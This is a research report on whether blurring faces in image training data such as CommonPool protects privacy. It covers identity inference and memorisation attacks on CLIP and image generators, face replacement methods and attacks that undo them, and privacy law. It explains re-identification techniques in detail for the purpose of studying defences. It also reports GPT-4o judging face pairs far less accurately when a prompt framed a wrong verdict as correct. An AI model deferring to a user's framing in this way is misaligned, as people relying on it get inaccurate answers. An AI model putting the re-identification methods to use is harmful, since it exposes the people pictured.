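The curators' best model trained only on CommonPool correctly labelled the gender of 91.7 percent of the unblurred faces in FairFace, the labelled set they had also used to check the detector. A second model, which was also trained on unblurred pictures from other sources, scored 93.9 percent, so training on unblurred faces seems to have added little. The two models' training data differed in other ways, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of blurring.

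The result for race is harder to interpret. The first model sorted FairFace's pictures into white and non-white with 86.4 percent accuracy. But only about 20 percent of those pictures show white people, so a program that always answered "non-white" would be right about 80 percent of the time. The model scored 86.2 percent on another set of faces with a larger share of white people, which is more convincing.

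The ImageNet models trained on blurred faces also respond to clear ones. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes a program that writes a short description of what activates each *neuron*, or small computing unit, in a network. The researchers applied it to 12 models trained on blurred ImageNet and the same 12 designs trained on the original images. They inspected by hand the neurons whose descriptions mentioned faces or parts of faces. The models trained on the original images had 213 neurons that responded selectively to human faces, and those trained on blurred images had 142. Several neurons in the models trained on blurred images responded mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces.

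Missed faces are a less likely explanation here than in CommonPool, because paid workers corrected ImageNet's face boxes. The models may have learned about eyes and noses from the many animals in ImageNet, or about the general shape of a face from the blurred human faces.

Race, gender and the presence of a face are properties that millions of people share, so a model could learn to recognise them from images of many people without learning anything about any particular person. These results therefore show that a model can still learn about faces in general when they are blurred, but not that it could recognise Anna Keller.

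### The experiment that seems to be missing

The direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether the faces are blurred, then run the identity inference attack on both. Nobody appears to have published such a test, though several studies come close.

Yang and colleagues trained matched models on clear and blurred ImageNet and compared how well they recognised objects and facial attributes. Mahloujifar and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, training MetaCLIP, a CLIP-type model, from scratch on 2.1 billion image-caption pairs with different kinds of face obfuscation. They compared how useful the resulting models were and found that pixelation did as well as blurring or better.

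*How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) tests whether models can recognise individuals, using six models that match pictures of the same person from different cameras. Their average score was 58.1 out of 100 with clear faces. It fell to 56.7 when only the test pictures had anonymised faces, and recovered to 57.4 after retraining on anonymised faces. However, the models could match people by their clothes and didn't have to learn anyone's name.

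The missing experiment could start with Conceptual Captions, because its captions contain no names. Researchers would add captioned pictures of a few hundred people and prepare five versions of the data.

| Version | Faces | Names in captions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Kept | Baseline |
| 2 | Blurred where a detector finds them | Kept | Reproduces CommonPool's method |
| 3 | All blurred, with boxes checked by hand | Kept | Shows the effect of missed faces |
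| 4 | All covered with a plain patch | Kept | Shows the effect of traces left in the blur |
| 5 | Clear | Removed | Tests deleting names instead |

They would train the same model design on each version, repeat each run three times, and test all the models with clear photographs taken on other occasions, so that the models could not identify people by the clothes they wore in the training images. A second round of tests with the faces covered would show how much the models relied on hair and build.

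If version 2 revealed many people and versions 3 and 4 revealed nobody, the cause would be faces the detector missed, and a better detector would largely solve the problem. If version 4 still revealed people, the model would have connected their names with something other than their faces, and no change to the faces could prevent that.

The test needs enough people to detect a moderate effect of blurring. With 100 people, a measured rate of 25 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which could hide such an effect. With 400 people, the margin is about 4 points. The test also needs several hundred people who are absent from the data, to avoid the weakness of the LAION result.

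A university laboratory could run this experiment. Five versions with three runs each make 15 models, fewer than the 18 small ones that Hintersdorf and colleagues trained. They used celebrities to protect the privacy of everyone else, but pictures donated by volunteers would give a better idea of the risk to ordinary people.

Version 5 matters because deleting names might protect people with less work than blurring faces. Hintersdorf and colleagues doubt that deleting names would be enough, because an attacker could replace the names in the 21 phrases with other details from captions, such as an occupation, home town or username.

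### What ten missed faces could mean

Until someone runs the experiment, a rough calculation can show how much may depend on missed faces. CommonPool's detector succeeded on about 90 percent of pictures with visible faces. If it had an independent 10 percent chance of missing each face, people would have the following numbers of faces left unblurred.

| Captioned pictures of the person | Expected clear faces | Chance of at least one |
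|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 | 1 | 65% |
| 100 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

After blurring, someone with 100 pictures would still have a clear face in about 10 of them, and 10 pictures were enough for the attack to reveal about two in three people in the small models. Without blurring, the attack would reveal more than 95 percent of people with 100 pictures. For someone with a single picture, blurring would lower the chance of being revealed from 24.9 percent to about 2.5 percent, assuming the model learned nothing from blurred pictures. On these numbers, blurring would protect people who rarely appear online far more than it would protect celebrities.

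But the calculation may mislead, because detectors do not miss faces at random. Hong and colleagues found that most of the missed faces in CommonPool were tiny. Out of 100 faces, a detector might miss none for a person who usually poses for portraits and 30 for someone who mostly appears in the background. The background faces would teach a model little, since CLIP models in the DataComp competition train on pictures shrunk to 224 pixels, which leaves a small face only a few pixels wide.

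CommonPool is also more than 4,000 times the size of Conceptual Captions, so ten pictures of one person make up a far smaller share of it. The largest DataComp training runs process 12.8 billion pictures, so training on the whole pool would use each picture about once instead of 50 times. Both differences should make individuals harder to learn. But LAION-400M is about 140 times the size of Conceptual Captions, and 25 to 50 pictures were still enough to reveal three in five people. Bigger models also revealed more people, with the largest LAION model nearly 12 percentage points above the smallest.

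Assuming that the model learns nothing from blurred pictures makes the estimate too low. If the training data includes 90 blurred pictures and 10 clear ones of Anna Keller, all with her name, the blurred ones can strengthen the model's association between her name and her hair or build.

### Pictures that a model remembers

A model can also retain details of particular training pictures, which is called *memorisation* in machine learning. This differs from learning general patterns, such as that kitchens usually have ovens. Researchers find the two hard to tell apart, because a model may predict that a training picture contained an oven only because the picture showed a kitchen.

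*Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) tests whether a model remembers individual training pictures by comparing it with a second model. The researchers take a strip of background from a training picture, leaving out the main subject, and use the first model's embedding of the strip to find similar pictures in a public collection. If those pictures mostly show badgers, they guess that the missing subject was a badger. They then repeat the test with the second model, which did not train on that picture. If only the first model leads to the right answer, it probably remembers the picture. Memorisation increased with model size, and changing one training setting reduced it considerably with little loss of accuracy.

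*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes how researchers later adapted this test to CLIP. They start from a training caption instead of a strip of background, retrieve public pictures that match it, and count how many objects from the original training picture appear in them. They again compare the results with those from a second model. The tests showed that CLIP can remember objects the caption does not mention.

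Suppose a model was trained on the photograph of the woman passing the bicycle shop, with the caption "City bikes from 400 euros". If prompting that model with the caption produced pictures of cello cases, and prompting another model with it did not, an attacker could infer that someone in the original photograph was carrying one, even if the woman's face was blurred. But the attacker would need other information to connect the cello case with her.

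The tests have known weaknesses. *Captured by Captions* (2025) notes that the CLIP version counts only objects and ignores visual patterns and how things are arranged. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) compares the original test with another measure and finds that they give conflicting results for models that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The paper suggests that this training may link backgrounds and subjects so strongly that the original test wrongly counts those links as memorization.

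Newer models that answer questions about pictures can memorise details irrelevant to their task. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model to identify the person in a picture and wrote a "favorite number" into each training picture. The model never had to read the number, but a membership inference test could still detect traces of it in the trained model. A name badge or a house number next to a blurred face might leave similar traces.

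Image generators can reveal the most because they produce pictures. Hong and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers prompted Stable Diffusion and Imagen with captions from the training data and got back images almost identical to the originals. Other researchers later reconstructed training images from Stable Diffusion without the captions. Blurring protects against these attacks because a generator that reproduces a blurred training picture gives the attacker a blurred face, unless the same person also appears unblurred elsewhere in the data. Training with differential privacy would protect people further by limiting how much any one picture could affect the model.

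A generator can also learn someone's face without storing any one photograph. Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, devised a test for this that needs no pictures of the person. They ask a generator for four images of a name, compute a face embedding e_i for each, and measure the spread around the average embedding ē:

δ = (1/4) Σ ‖e_i − ē‖²

If the generator has learned the person's face, the four images look alike and δ is small, whereas faces it makes up to fit the name vary more. The test also compares the faces with those generated for other names, because a resemblance suggests that the generator made up a generic face.

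Alper and colleagues applied the test to 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages and to a similar invented name for each, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. For one version of Stable Diffusion, the test distinguished real names from invented ones with over 90 percent accuracy among the better-known half. For the least-known tenth, it did no better than chance with any of the four generators. Most people are less well known than anyone with a Wikipedia page, so a generator is unlikely to produce a bystander's face from a name alone.

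### Refusing to name someone and being unable to

A developer can train a chatbot to decline when a user asks who is in a photograph, but the model may still have learned the connection between the face and the name. If it has, a differently worded question or further training might lead it to reveal the name. Blurring the training data is meant to provide stronger protection by preventing the model from learning the connection, since no prompt can extract what the model never learned.

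Refusals don't prevent people from identifying faces with a plain CLIP model, because anyone who has the model can compare a face with as many names as they like.

Researchers have tried to remove such connections after training. The method in *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* adjusts a CLIP model so that every photograph of a chosen person gets the same neutral embedding, whatever else it shows. When the researchers removed one or two people this way, the model no longer revealed any of them. Removing many faces at once was harder than removing many names.

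A model that passes one test of this kind may fail another. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that had supposedly forgotten particular people could still give facts about them, identify them, link separate records about them, or piece together who they were. Some models did not give the chosen facts but still succeeded at the other tasks. Tests of blurring would need to be as broad, because a model that cannot produce Anna Keller's name might still recognise that two photographs show the same singer.

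That ability can be enough to identify someone. Sony and colleagues gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, 200 pairs of press photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. AdaFace had judged half of the pairs wrongly. When the question was neutral, GPT-4o was right about all 200, although it may have recognised some of the people, since the collection is old and widely copied. When the question presented AdaFace's verdict as correct, GPT-4o was right about only 116. An attacker with a clear photograph of a stranger could ask a model to compare it with each portrait on a company's staff page. The model would not need to have seen the stranger in training, so blurring her face in the training data would not prevent the attack.

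## Whether removing or replacing faces protects better than blurring

Blurring leaves some information about the face in the picture, which recognition programs can use and models may learn from. A dataset builder could instead cover the face, average it with other people's, replace it with an artificial one, or drop the picture. Todt and colleagues found that averaged and newly generated faces were the hardest to reverse, but both are harder to produce than a blur.

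### Covering the face

A solid patch works because it makes every face look the same, so no program can tell people apart by face. Newton, Sweeney and Malin (2003) tested this on sets of 200 portraits in *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images*, the report that introduced parrot recognition. Their program recognised every unaltered portrait and none of the fully covered ones, even when the attacker covered the gallery faces too.

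Covering part of the face did not reliably prevent recognition. A bar over the eyes cut the recognition rate to 2 percent when the gallery was unaltered, but the rate returned to 100 percent once the attacker added the same bar to the gallery photographs. A mask over the eyes and nose gave almost the same result. The test favoured the attacker because the gallery held the same photographs that the researchers had masked. An attacker with a different photograph of the person would do worse.

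*FDeID-Toolbox* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) compared 17 methods of de-identifying faces using modern face recognition programs, set to wrongly match 1 in 1,000 pairs of strangers. On one set of photographs, three programs still matched 83 to 87 percent of faces after a blur with a radius of 10 pixels, but only 0.3 to 0.6 percent of faces under a black mask. The blur figure may not apply to CommonPool, where the blur radius increases with the size of the face.

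In the ImageNet experiments, covering faces reduced accuracy barely more than blurring them did. For models that only need to recognise objects, a patch therefore seems the better choice. It would suit an image generator less well, because the generator might learn to draw people with patches for faces.

The patch would also need a hard edge. If it faded into the photograph the way CommonPool's blur does, small background faces would stay mostly visible.

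### Dropping pictures that show people

Dropping a picture protects people more than any change to the face, because the caption, clothes, background and link disappear from the dataset too. It also discards the most data. CommonPool's detector found faces in about a quarter of the pictures, so dropping those would remove 3.2 billion of 12.8 billion. Roughly 800 million of the discarded pictures would contain no real face, if the detector's false alarms were as common as in the curators' test. At least 100 million pictures whose faces the detector missed would stay in the dataset, as would pictures of people seen from behind, unless the builder also used a body detector.

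Removing images that contain faces would shrink some categories much more than others. Nearly all of ImageNet's bridegroom pictures contain a face, so that category would almost vanish. A model could still learn what a parked bicycle looks like but would have few examples of anyone riding one. *FaceSafe*, a 2025 workshop paper on replacing faces, states that removing sensitive images often makes the resulting models perform worse.

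Dataset builders could also replace the person's whole figure with the static background, as Gross, Sweeney and colleagues describe. A fixed camera can record that background when nobody is there, but for a single web photograph a program would have to invent it.

### Averaging k faces

In a 2005 journal article, Newton and colleagues described *k-Same*, which applies k-anonymity to faces. They wanted to keep a face in the picture but still offer a privacy guarantee. The method starts with a set of portraits, one per person, cropped and aligned so that the eyes are always in the same place.

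1. Pick a portrait and find the k−1 others that most resemble it.
2. Average the k portraits pixel by pixel.
3. Replace each of the k portraits with a copy of the average.
4. Repeat with the remaining portraits. When fewer than 2k are left, treat them all as one group.

Suppose 200 portraits are divided into groups of k = 5. At one pixel, the five portraits in a group have brightness values of 109, 120, 131, 140 and 150. All five released portraits have the average, 130, at that pixel. The release contains 40 different faces, each appearing five times.

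A recognition program receives the same image for all five members of a group, so it gives the same name each time, and that name can be right for only one of them. It can therefore name at most 40 of the 200 people correctly, or 1 in 5. Guessing at random among the five does no better on average. For groups of k people, the limit is 1/k for any recognition program, including future ones, whereas blurring offers no such guarantee. In tests of this grouping method on sets of 805 faces, with k from 2 to 100, the recognition rate stayed below 1/k.

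Averaging faces can change their expression. Gross, Airoldi and colleagues, in *Integrating Utility into Face De-Identification*, show a neutral face that appears to smile after averaging with k = 5. Their remedy, *k-Same-Select*, sorts the portraits by a property such as expression or gender, then averages only within each class.

### Why the guarantee fails on web pictures

k-Same requires one picture per person, but web collections often contain many. Suppose a collection has five similar portraits of Anna Keller, the invented singer. They resemble one another more than they resemble anyone else's, so k-Same may group them together and publish five copies of an average Anna Keller. *IdentityDP* (2021) notes that repeated pictures of the same person can weaken the protection in this way. To prevent it, a builder would have to work out which pictures show the same person, which means running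 face recognition on everyone in the collection.

Putting each of her portraits in a different group would not fully solve the problem. If the captions show that the pictures belong together, an attacker could look for the one person who fits all the groups, much as Alice's employer compared the records of two hospitals.

The method also needs the complete set of pictures before it can form groups, so it cannot process a single new photograph. CommonPool's users download different selections at different times, and some links no longer work, so a user may be unable to fetch all five originals needed to compute an average. The curators could have computed the averages themselves, but would then have had to distribute the altered pictures. *k same net* (2019) describes a later version in which a neural network generates a face that combines several people's features. This version's guarantee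 also covers only a fixed set of people.

Web photographs are also unsuitable for the method of Newton and colleagues, who used frontal portraits with the positions of the eyes and nose already marked. Faces in web photographs appear at all angles, and small errors in alignment produce double outlines.

More basically, the 1/k limit applies only to cropped portraits. If a dataset builder pastes the same average face into five street scenes, the pictures still differ, because only one shows a woman with a lanyard and a cello case. Newton and colleagues acknowledge that clothes, behaviour and companions can still identify people.

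They also warn that someone could identify all k members of a group and act against them together. If every portrait came from the same protest, an employer who worked out which five people's faces had been averaged together would know that all five had attended. The neighbour in the clinic example learned a diagnosis in the same way, without finding the patient's record.

### Generating a new face

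Some replacement programs erase the original face and fill the gap, which is called *inpainting*. DeepPrivacy, a program from 2019, removes the face, keeps the positions of five key points, and has a neural network generate a face that fits them and the surrounding picture. The network never receives the erased face, so it cannot leave traces of it in the new one, but it also cannot copy the person's expression, age or gender.

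*FaceSafe* inpaints with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. It generates several artificial versions of each face, with demographic attributes the user can specify. Its developers applied it to 12,000 images from LAION-400M and a collection of celebrity portraits, and report that it eliminates privacy risks without a significant loss of image quality or diversity. The privacy claim is too strong, because replacing a face leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. CommonPool also has about a million times as many pictures as they used.

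Other programs edit the existing face, which can keep more of its expression and pose but may also preserve traces of its identity. *HYDRO* (Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues, 2026) describes a program designed to remove those traces.

1. A neural network changes the face while trying to preserve its pose, expression and direction of gaze.
2. The program adds random noise to hide any remaining traces of the original identity.
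3. A diffusion model removes the noise in a single step.
4. The program blends the new face into the original picture.

In training, the network receives an identity penalty of 1 + cos θ, where θ is the angle between the embeddings of the old and new faces. The penalty falls from 2 when the embeddings point in the same direction to 0 when they point in opposite directions.

Recognition programs matched almost none of HYDRO's faces to the originals. HYDRO also preserved pose, expression and gaze better than DeepPrivacy and other earlier methods, but it made visible errors when a face was at an extreme angle or behind a hand. These tests did not measure how well a model would perform after training on the faces.

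### Undoing a replacement

An artificial face can look like a stranger and still contain enough information to recover the original. Rosberg and colleagues tested this by training a network for each replacement method to reconstruct original faces, using pairs of original and replaced faces. They then gave each network new replaced faces and checked whether recognition programs could match the reconstructions to the right people. The table shows the average success rate of five programs at two false match rates.

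| Replacement method | 1 false match in 1,000 | 1 false match in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 100% | 97% |
| G2Face | 100% | 89% |
| FIVA | 94% | 72% |
| RiDDLE | 47% | 17% |
| HYDRO without noise and diffusion | 97% | 77% |
| HYDRO | 8% | 2% |

The steps that add and remove noise account for nearly all of HYDRO's resistance. This attack is realistic for a public dataset because, if the builder publishes the replacement software, anyone can run it on portraits from elsewhere to produce as many training pairs as they like.

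Another useful test would be a parrot attack, in which an attacker runs HYDRO on a gallery and compares the results with the protected images. HYDRO's training pushes a new face's embedding away from the original's, so two photographs of one person might receive similar new faces, which the attacker could match. Drawing each new identity at random, as Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Beyond Inference Intervention*, should make this matching harder.

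Some developers make replacement reversible on purpose, for example so that police can recover a face from security footage. G2Face hides the original face inside the new picture, and recovering it takes no secret key. *Secure and Reversible Face Anonymization with Diffusion Models* (Labarbarie, Itier and Puech, 2025) reports that two of three recognition programs matched 76 and 80 percent of the recovered faces. A training set doesn't need this feature, so its builder should choose a method without it.

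### Altering the picture before the replacement

Another attack alters the picture before the program replaces the face. FIVA, one of the programs in the table, computes the face's embedding with a recognition program called an *identity encoder*, then picks a new identity some distance from that embedding. If the alteration makes the encoder compute the wrong embedding, the new identity may end up close to the real one.

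Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, tested ten kinds of alteration, including artificial fog and faint patterns of noise. They averaged results over six recognition programs at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Without alteration, 0.17 percent of the replaced faces still matched their owners. That share rose to 20.1 percent when the attacker had FIVA's own encoder and could tailor the alterations to it. It was 7.4 to 8.9 percent with three similar encoders and 1.7 percent with a less similar one. At a stricter false match rate of 1 in 100,000, it was 7.3 percent with FIVA's own encoder and 1.2 to 1.6 percent with the three similar ones.

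Attackers can seldom use this method on scraped images, because they would have to alter a picture before the dataset builder downloads it. Mostly, only the people who upload the picture or run the website can do that, and they already have the original face. Rosberg and colleagues also tested a simple defence. They slightly blurred the copy that the encoder receives, which removed most of the added noise without blurring the final picture. At the stricter false match rate, this reduced the leak almost to zero.

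### What a new face costs

A replacement face has to hide who someone is without changing the details a model should learn. The table gives some of the toolbox results on both requirements. The second column shows the range across three recognition programs, again at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The other columns show how often classifiers correctly identified the person's gender and which of seven expressions they had. CIAGAN is an older program that generates new faces.

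| Method | Matched to the owner | Gender correct | Expression correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94–96% | 94.4% | 70.5% |
| Blur, radius 10 pixels | 83–87% | 94.0% | 54.1% |
| Black mask | 0.3–0.6% | 65.4% | 14.6% |
| k-Same, k = 5 | 0.5–0.9% | 70.7% | 18.0% |
| CIAGAN | 2.0–2.3% | 56.6% | 29.0% |
| G2Face | 53–63% | 90.6% | 63.3% |

None of the 17 methods, which did not include HYDRO, combined strong privacy with nearly unchanged attributes and high image quality. Results also depend on how researchers run a method. On a collection of press photographs, Wei and colleagues matched 76 to 88 percent of G2Face's replacement faces to the people originally photographed, whereas Labarbarie and colleagues matched at most 1.1 percent at the same false match rate. The reason for the difference is unclear, so a builder would need to test the exact software and settings it plans to use.

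Replacement faces of the wrong gender or ethnicity could distort a training set. If a program gives a female mechanic a man's face, the picture contradicts its caption and the model has one fewer example of a woman doing that job. A generator that produces some kinds of faces too often would repeat this bias across the whole collection. *FaceSafe* lets the builder set the demographic mix, but the builder then has to decide what it should be.

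A new face may also resemble a real person by chance, so a viewer could wrongly conclude that this person was at a protest. The risk is greater with two of the toolbox's k-Same variants, which hide the original person well but use someone else's real face instead of an average of several faces.

With enough graphics cards, the computing time needed to replace faces is manageable even for a very large dataset. HYDRO takes about 62 milliseconds per face on a powerful card. At that speed, replacing the faces in CommonPool's roughly 7 billion boxes would take one card about 14 years, or a thousand cards about five days, not counting the time to find the faces and download the pictures. However, CommonPool leaves the blurring to its users, so each would have to repeat this work unless the curators distributed the altered pictures.

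These costs make replacement most attractive for training image generators, which need to learn what faces look like.

### The rest of the picture

Covering, averaging and replacing change only the face. Rosberg and colleagues consider it an advantage that HYDRO leaves hair, hats, glasses, clothes and background untouched, because a model can still learn from them. But an attacker can use the same details to identify people, as Oh and colleagues did with people whose heads were blacked out.

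Like blurring, the three methods depend on a detector to find each face, and none of them removes a name from a caption or takes the original photograph offline.

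## What law and formal privacy theory count as protection

Privacy laws mostly apply only to data about identifiable people, so a dataset builder whose blurring meets the legal test escapes most of the law's duties. Rijo (2026) therefore argues in *Explaining de-identification* that de-identifying data is more a legal exercise than a technical one. But the tests differ from place to place, and the same photograph can pass some and fail others.

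Even if the woman's face in the bicycle photograph is well blurred, the caption still names the town, the dataset includes the picture's web address, and her lanyard and cello case are visible.

### The US list of identifiers

The HIPAA Privacy Rule, the US federal rule on health records, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. It does not cover a bicycle shop, so suppose instead that the picture came from an American clinic and the woman was a patient on her way in. The rule gives the clinic two ways to de-identify the picture.

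The simpler way is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, places smaller than a state, exact dates, fingerprints and "full face photographic images and any comparable images". The clinic must remove these for the patient and for her relatives, household members and employers. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify her.

Besides blurring the face, the clinic would have to delete the town, the date and the firm's name on the lanyard. The rule does not define a "comparable image", so it is unclear whether a blurred face is one. The cello case matters only if it counts as a "unique identifying characteristic", the catch-all at the end of the list. If the clinic published a link to the original image, it could hardly claim not to know where the link led.

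The other way is to have a statistical expert determine, and document, that the risk of identification is very small. The expert has to consider what the expected recipients could do with the picture and any other information reasonably available to them. For a picture on the open web, the recipients include the woman's colleagues, and the available information includes the staff page and the orchestra's programme. An expert who considered both would probably not approve the picture. But the rule sets no number for "very small", so another expert might disagree.

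### Means reasonably likely to be used

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has no such list. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the data's holder "or another person" is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

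EU judges have narrowed this test a little. A means of identification does not count if the law forbids it or if it would take disproportionate effort, so that the real risk is insignificant. In 2024 the Court of Justice applied the test to a case much like a blurred photograph. An EU body had issued a press release about a person without naming them, and the court considered whether readers could identify the person by combining the text with information on the internet.

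By this standard, the blurred bicycle photograph is almost certainly personal data while the original is online, because opening a link takes almost no effort. If the original is no longer online, that depends on the other clues. Someone could compare the lanyard, the staff page and the concert programme in an afternoon. Without the lanyard and the cello case, an investigator might have to consider tens of thousands of women, and the picture could well be anonymous.

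That answer can change, because the test takes account of technological development. Language models can now identify the person behind an anonymous account for a few dollars, so more means of identification are "reasonably likely" to be used than when CommonPool's curators published their table.

In 2014 the EU's privacy regulators set out three criteria for judging whether a dataset is anonymous.

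- **Singling out:** can someone isolate the records of one person?
- **Linking:** can someone connect two records about the same person or group?
- **Inference:** can someone deduce a fact about a person with significant probability?

The bicycle photograph does badly on all three criteria because it shows one particular woman, her coat could link it to other pictures from the same day, and the lanyard suggests where she works. Failing a criterion calls for a thorough evaluation of the risk, though it does not automatically make data personal. Almost any photograph of a person would need this evaluation.

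The regulators also judged that k-anonymity prevents singling out but not linking or inference, though Cohen's attacks later put that in doubt. They thought differential privacy might reduce all three risks.

### Whether it matters who holds the picture

Lawyers disagreed about whether the same data could be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another until the EU's highest court ruled on the question in September 2025, in EDPS v SRB.

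The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), describes how the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency responsible for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The agency passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte in *pseudonymised* form, meaning that it replaced each name with a code and kept the key. The EU's privacy supervisor held that Deloitte had received personal data and that the agency should have told the commenters about the transfer.

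The court decided that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the agency, which had the key, but might not be for Deloitte. The full judgment, reproduced on the legal site Lexploria, sets two conditions for the comments not to count as personal data for Deloitte. It must be unable to undo the coding, and unable to identify the commenters by other means, such as "cross-checking with other factors", which is a linkage attack.

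Under the judgment, if a later recipient may reasonably be able to identify the people concerned, the data counts as personal for that recipient and for the transfer itself. The duty to inform people depends on what the original collector knew when it collected the data, so the agency had to tell the commenters about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

The blurred bicycle photograph may be anonymous to a company that receives it without its caption or web address, if no other copy is online. Someone who builds a dataset with CommonPool's table, however, has links to the original pictures, so the table works much like the agency's key. A builder who publishes blurred pictures openly also can't rely on one recipient being unable to identify the woman, because another may be her employer.

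The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national regulators sit, has drafted *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (EDPB, 2026). Chatzitheodorou (2026) writes in *It's all 'relative'* that, under the draft, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026.

The GDPR's definition of personal data could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person, even if a possible later recipient could. This would weaken the court's rule on passing data on. The member states' governments rejected the change. They settled their position in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026) on 21 October, and White reports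 in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. They must now negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and the existing definition applies until the two sides agree.

### California and the public web

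California's Consumer Privacy Act excludes *deidentified* information, which nobody could reasonably link to a particular consumer or use to infer something about them. A business using this exclusion must take reasonable measures to prevent re-identification, publicly promise not to attempt it, and bind every recipient by contract to the same rules. The bicycle photograph would not qualify as deidentified because of its caption and link. A business that released even a perfectly blurred dataset under an open licence like CommonPool's would not meet the contract requirement, because that licence does not forbid re-identification.

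The Act also does not treat "publicly available" information as personal. This second exclusion could matter far more than the first, because CommonPool's pictures all came from the web. If it applies to a photograph, blurring the face does not change the photograph's status under the Act.

Hong and colleagues argue that the exclusion for publicly available information covers much less than it seems to. To rely on it, a business needs a reasonable basis to believe that the person lawfully made the information public, or that it comes from widely distributed media. Scraping billions of pictures involves no such judgement about any of them. The exclusion also leaves out information that someone shared with a restricted audience, and biometric information that a business collected without the person's knowledge. Nor does it cover the embeddings and labels that dataset builders add, since these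 were never public.

The woman outside the shop did not publish the picture, so the business can't say that she made it public. But a shop's open web page might count as widely distributed media. Hong and colleagues think that phrase was meant for journalism and deliberately public communications, but a company's lawyers would surely read it more broadly.

### Hong and colleagues on CommonPool

Hong and colleagues found résumés, identity documents and unblurred faces in CommonPool, and concluded that it contains personal data under the GDPR and the laws of California and Oregon. They argue that the curators' blurring was not legally sufficient, because the law still applies to data that has been incompletely anonymised. They add that an incomplete attempt could count against a dataset builder, because it shows that the builder knew of the risk.

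These laws apply to different groups. California's Act covers only for-profit businesses above a certain size, so it probably applies to a large company that trains a model on CommonPool but not to academic curators in the United States. The GDPR applies to anyone in the EU who uses the dataset. It may also apply to foreign companies, since European regulators have already applied it to Clearview AI's scraping of faces.

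Under the GDPR, a company would need a legal basis for using the pictures. Because it could not get consent from everyone pictured, it would have to show that it has a legitimate interest, that it needs the data, and that people's rights do not outweigh that interest. It would also have to inform the people pictured, or publish a general notice if reaching them is impossible, and be ready to find and delete one person's pictures among billions. In Oregon, a company needs consent to process any personal data about a child. Hong and colleagues doubt that anyone could meet all these duties with a collection of this size.

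These are scholars' arguments, not court findings. They are strongest for the collection as a whole, where a few thousand legible résumés would be enough to make the law apply. They do not show that a single well-blurred picture with a generic caption and a dead link is personal data.

Blurring can also help a developer legally even if it doesn't make the images anonymous. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (EDPB, 2026) list anonymising or pseudonymising data after collection among the ways to keep only the data a developer needs. Safeguards can also help a company's interest outweigh people's rights. But the board wrote in 2024 that measures the law already requires do not count as extra mitigation, so a company that was required to blur faces may get no further credit for doing it.

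### When a trained model is anonymous

Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB in September 2024 whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. In December, the board replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (EDPB, 2024) that regulators must decide case by case. Training can leave personal information "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if nobody designed the model to reveal it.

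For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

1. that someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model, and
2. that someone obtains such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident.

A regulator should consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download therefore needs more resistance to attack than a model that only a company's employees can reach. The developer has to supply evidence of that resistance, including tests against membership inference, reconstruction of training data and similar attacks. The board warns that passing these tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

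This standard is demanding because the risk must be insignificant for every person. The identity inference attack worked on most of the celebrities tested in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, so the developer would not meet the standard even if the same models have learned nothing about most people. It is still unknown whether blurring the training faces would change that.

Under the opinion, the GDPR does not apply to the later operation of a truly anonymous model, even if the developer trained it on data it had no right to use. The developer can still face penalties for collecting the data.

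### Differential privacy

All these legal tests require a guess about what attackers know and can do. Theorists have tried to avoid that guess with differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It limits what an attacker can learn about any one person's data, whatever else the attacker knows or later finds out.

The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A computation M, which must involve some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if for every such pair and every set of possible results S

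Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε is small, any result is almost as likely without a person's record as with it, so the result can reveal little about whether the record was included or what it contained. The parameter δ is a small allowance for failure, which researchers usually set well below one divided by the number of records.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain picture was in the training data. If we ignore δ, seeing the model can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. The attacker's confidence can then rise to at most 52 percent with ε = 0.1, 73 percent with ε = 1, and 88 percent with ε = 2.

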